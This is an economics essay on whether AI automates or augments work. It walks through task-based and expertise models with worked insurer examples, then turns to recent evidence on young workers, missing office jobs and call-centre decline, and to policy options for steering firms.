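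A tool can also replace someone who never uses it. At Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, so a manager might give the AI to one of two colleagues and no longer need the other. An augmenting tool can be what economists call a complement to a worker, if a better or cheaper version raises demand for her work, or a substitute, if it lowers demand.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

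The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more and demand for the remaining human tasks rises (the productivity effect). Firms may also create new tasks that people do better than machines.

Suppose an insurer's staff spend an hour on each claim, and software takes over the half hour they spend pricing the damage. Lower costs let the insurer cut premiums, which brings in a fifth more customers and claims. The insurer also starts spending 15 minutes advising each claimant on how to prevent another burst pipe.

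| | Claims a week | Human minutes per claim | Human hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 |
| After displacement | 1,000 | 30 | 500 |
| With the productivity effect | 1,200 | 30 | 600 |
| With new tasks | 1,200 | 45 | 900 |

The insurer now needs 10% fewer hours. To get back to 1,000 hours, it would have to find 20 minutes of new work per claim. Hours would fall just as much if the software automated nothing but let assessors do every task in half the time, so augmentation can also reduce jobs. Cheaper claims handling doesn't cause more burst pipes, so the extra claims come mostly from other insurers, whose assessors lose the work. Households may, however, spend what they save on premiums on other things that people produce.

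In this model, automation lowers the share of income that goes to wages, and new tasks raise it. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers had types of jobs introduced since 1970. Such work pays more because it needs expertise that few people have yet. But these jobs took about half a century to reach that share, and AI may displace people much faster.

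### The Turing Trap and the reply to it

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that firms have too much incentive to automate. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks building machines to imitate people reduces workers' economic and political bargaining power.

Suppose a claims assessor's work is worth €300 a day to an insurer. If nobody can settle claims without her, she can bargain over the whole €300. Once an AI agent can do the same work for €20 a day, threatening to leave won't get her more than €20. If the agent instead does things she can't do, the insurer still needs her, and she can insist on a share of what she and the agent produce together.

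Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have excess incentives to automate work. Engineers can use human performance as a ready-made target, and executives can replace a worker with a machine more easily than they can redesign a whole process. Taxes also favor automation. If a firm earns a billion dollars with a thousand employees, the government collects payroll and income tax as well as tax on the profit, but if the firm earns the same amount with no employees, the government collects only the tax on the profit.

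Brynjolfsson also expects augmentation to create far more value eventually, because it gives people new abilities while imitation only reproduces old ones. This argument is less convincing now that AI systems doing a mathematician's job have proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. Automating a human task can also produce something new.

The bargaining argument also fails if the worker is easy to replace with another person. The experienced assessor lost her advantage to trainees, even though the trainees and the software depended on each other.

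Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that who gains depends more on whose tasks a machine takes over than on whether it automates anything. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which let people who could drive but didn't know the streets compete for passengers. An article from the Rotman School of Management summarises this as "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." A tool can also widen inequality without automating anyone's job if it complements a few people with rare skills.

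The reply weakens the case for a general preference for augmentation. But the new drivers' gain may not last, because in some cities software now does the driving too. A general-purpose agent can also take over neighbouring tasks, so it might open an occupation to newcomers and close it again within a few years.

### Which skills keep their value

In a later model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separate skill at carrying out work from judgement. One kind of judgement is spotting the next improvement worth making. If a worker spots one with probability γ each round, stops when she fails to, and gains M from each improvement, the expected value of her work is

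V = γM / (1 − γ)

V equals M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4M for one with γ = 0.8. If a tool raises M from €100 to €150, the first worker's output rises in value by €50 and the second's by €200, so the gap between them grows from €300 to €450. But the same tool narrows the gap between people who carry out work well and people who do it clumsily. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect inequality to fall at first, as tools replace skill in carrying out work, and perhaps to rise later, as differences in judgement matter more.

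Another kind of judgement is knowing what to do with a prediction, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis. Better tools usually make this judgement more valuable too, unless people cut their effort so much that the results suffer. Both conclusions depend on people supplying the judgement. Physicists still find agents poor at choosing research questions, but an agent that learned to spot its own improvements would take over γ as well.

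Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, looked at what happened to occupations that had already lost tasks to machines. Where automation removed the less expert tasks, wages rose and employment fell. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. Teaching slides from MIT (2026) apply the theory to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| | Expert tasks automated | Inexpert tasks automated |
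|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Up | Up |
| Expertise the job requires | Down | Up |
| Employment | Up | Flat or down |
| Wages | Flat or down | Up |

If software only types up invoices, the assessor's remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can ask for higher pay. Many more people could do her job if the software prices the damage and leaves her to phone homeowners.

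The two outcomes are hard to rank, because in one more people have the job, and in the other the people who have it earn more. Part of the wage rise may also come from a change in who does the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson explain that harder work drives out the less expert workers, which raises average pay in an occupation even if nobody who stays gets a raise. But they also expect the remaining expertise to become more valuable.

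### AI that assists and AI that works alone

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs study what difference it makes whether AI can do a job without a person. In their model, people who know less do the ordinary work and pass the problems they can't solve to people who know more. An AI that only assists can help with these problems but can't do a job on its own. It gives the least knowledgeable people cheap help and competes with the experts who used to provide it.

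An autonomous AI can do the ordinary work too, so it competes with the least knowledgeable people. Experts, meanwhile, get more help from below than they ever had. If workers solve a share z of their cases alone, and a question takes the expert h times as long as a case takes a worker, one expert can support

n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

workers. With h = 0.1, that is 20 juniors who each solve half their cases, or 100 AI agents that each solve nine in ten.

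Ide and Talamàs conclude that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. They also find that total output is higher with autonomous AI, so limiting AI to assistance would protect the people who know least but make the economy smaller. Experts gain from autonomous AI only while they can solve problems that it can't, and in some fields few people still can.

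### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the closest test of these theories so far. It uses records up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms, and sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The number in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

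These firms show no sign of mass job loss. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. The 19% is a relative gap between groups, not a count of lost jobs. If two groups of occupations start with 100 workers each and ten young people choose jobs in the second instead of the first, the first ends up 18% smaller than the second, even though everyone is employed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2%.

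The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to augment their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits the idea that the choice between automation and augmentation matters for jobs. But the labels for how people use AI in each occupation come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which doesn't record what users do with Claude's answers. The main results use the index's March 2025 release, which covers only chat and came out before most firms had agents. Occupations where people hand over whole tasks probably also differ in other ways, such as how easily someone can check the output.

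Employment of young workers also fell in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. A senior programmer with an agent may no longer need a junior, and the agent would then complement the senior and replace the junior. The steady base pay fits this explanation less well, since a more valuable senior should eventually earn more.

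The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT was released. The gap is also larger at these firms than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

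By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The paper used the government's monthly household survey, and counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one made no difference. This finding and the earlier one could both be true if graduates who would once have become junior programmers are taking other jobs, perhaps worse ones, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

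*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found roughly the reverse of the payroll pattern. Across 321 occupations, it reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 where Claude use was high, and no detectable effect on employment. Averages for whole occupations could easily miss a fall in employment limited to people under 26. The wage effect was largest among service workers and the lowest paid. Their wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so the later slowdown may have little to do with AI.

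### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the missing workers are mostly people firms never hired. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed.

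The estimated shortfall depends on the growth trend used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the 2015 to 2019 trend of 1.9% a year and got a shortfall about twice as large as the later estimate, which uses the slower trend since 2005. He may also have counted different sectors. On a base of about 30 million jobs, assuming half a percentage point more growth a year for seven years adds about a million missing jobs.

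The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022. ChatGPT was released on the last day of that month. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree are more likely causes, and the researchers mention both. These sectors have since kept producing more with fewer people, which could be due to AI or to firms having hired too many people in 2021.

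Call centres are a narrower case, where chatbots do much the same work as people. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while the other work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely cause there, but the comparison doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to apps.

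Only about 11% of people who leave call centres in these countries for other jobs move up to technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Job growth in the Philippines seems to contradict the global figures. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that the country's call-centre jobs nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Much of that growth must have come before capable chatbots existed. But American firms may also be replacing domestic staff with cheaper workers abroad whom AI has made more productive, so some jobs lost in the United States may have moved to the Philippines rather than been automated.

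AI is a plausible cause of part of the fall in entry-level hiring and part of the decline in call centres, but none of these data sets measures how much it contributed. They mostly compare occupations or sectors, without recording which firms adopted AI or what they used it for. Comparing adopters with other firms would help, but adopters may already have been growing faster or planning cuts. Firms may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year, so AI can affect jobs before it does any of the work.

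### Can policy steer firms towards augmentation?

If Brynjolfsson is right, governments already steer firms toward automation by taxing employment more heavily than machines. Removing that bias would let firms choose augmentation where it is actually cheaper or better. Firms also ignore some of the harm that automating does to their industry. An insurer that stops hiring trainees saves their wages, but the industry will later have fewer experienced assessors, because other insurers would have hired some of those trainees once they had experience.

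RAISE US has more than $500 million and is working with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah on retraining. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US is also exploring changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people working. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which sell AI and may prefer retraining and tax breaks to restrictions on it.

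Agrawal and colleagues object that the distinction between automation and augmentation is a poor basis for taxes and subsidies. Taxing navigation software because it automates taxi drivers' knowledge would have protected those drivers but harmed everyone the software let into the trade. A subsidy for augmentation could go to tools that make a few top performers more productive and their colleagues redundant. Officials would also struggle to distinguish augmentation from automation. An insurer could claim the subsidy by having one assessor click "approve" on every settlement. And if augmentation often prepares a task for automation, as Raisch and Krakowski argue, the government might end up paying for that preparation.

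Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would leave the choice of technology to firms and aim for full employment. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. When workers have several job offers, they can demand better pay whether or not their tools augment them. But a laid-off assessor may not want to become a carer, and the plan depends on governments being able to tax the gains from AI.

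Cutting payroll taxes would also avoid the problem of definition, because an employer would save on every employee, whatever they do with the software. But most of the money would go to jobs that were never at risk, and no plausible cut would close the gap between a €300 assessor and a €20 agent. A cut could matter where the two cost about the same, or where the insurer is deciding whether to hire a trainee who won't be much use for two years.
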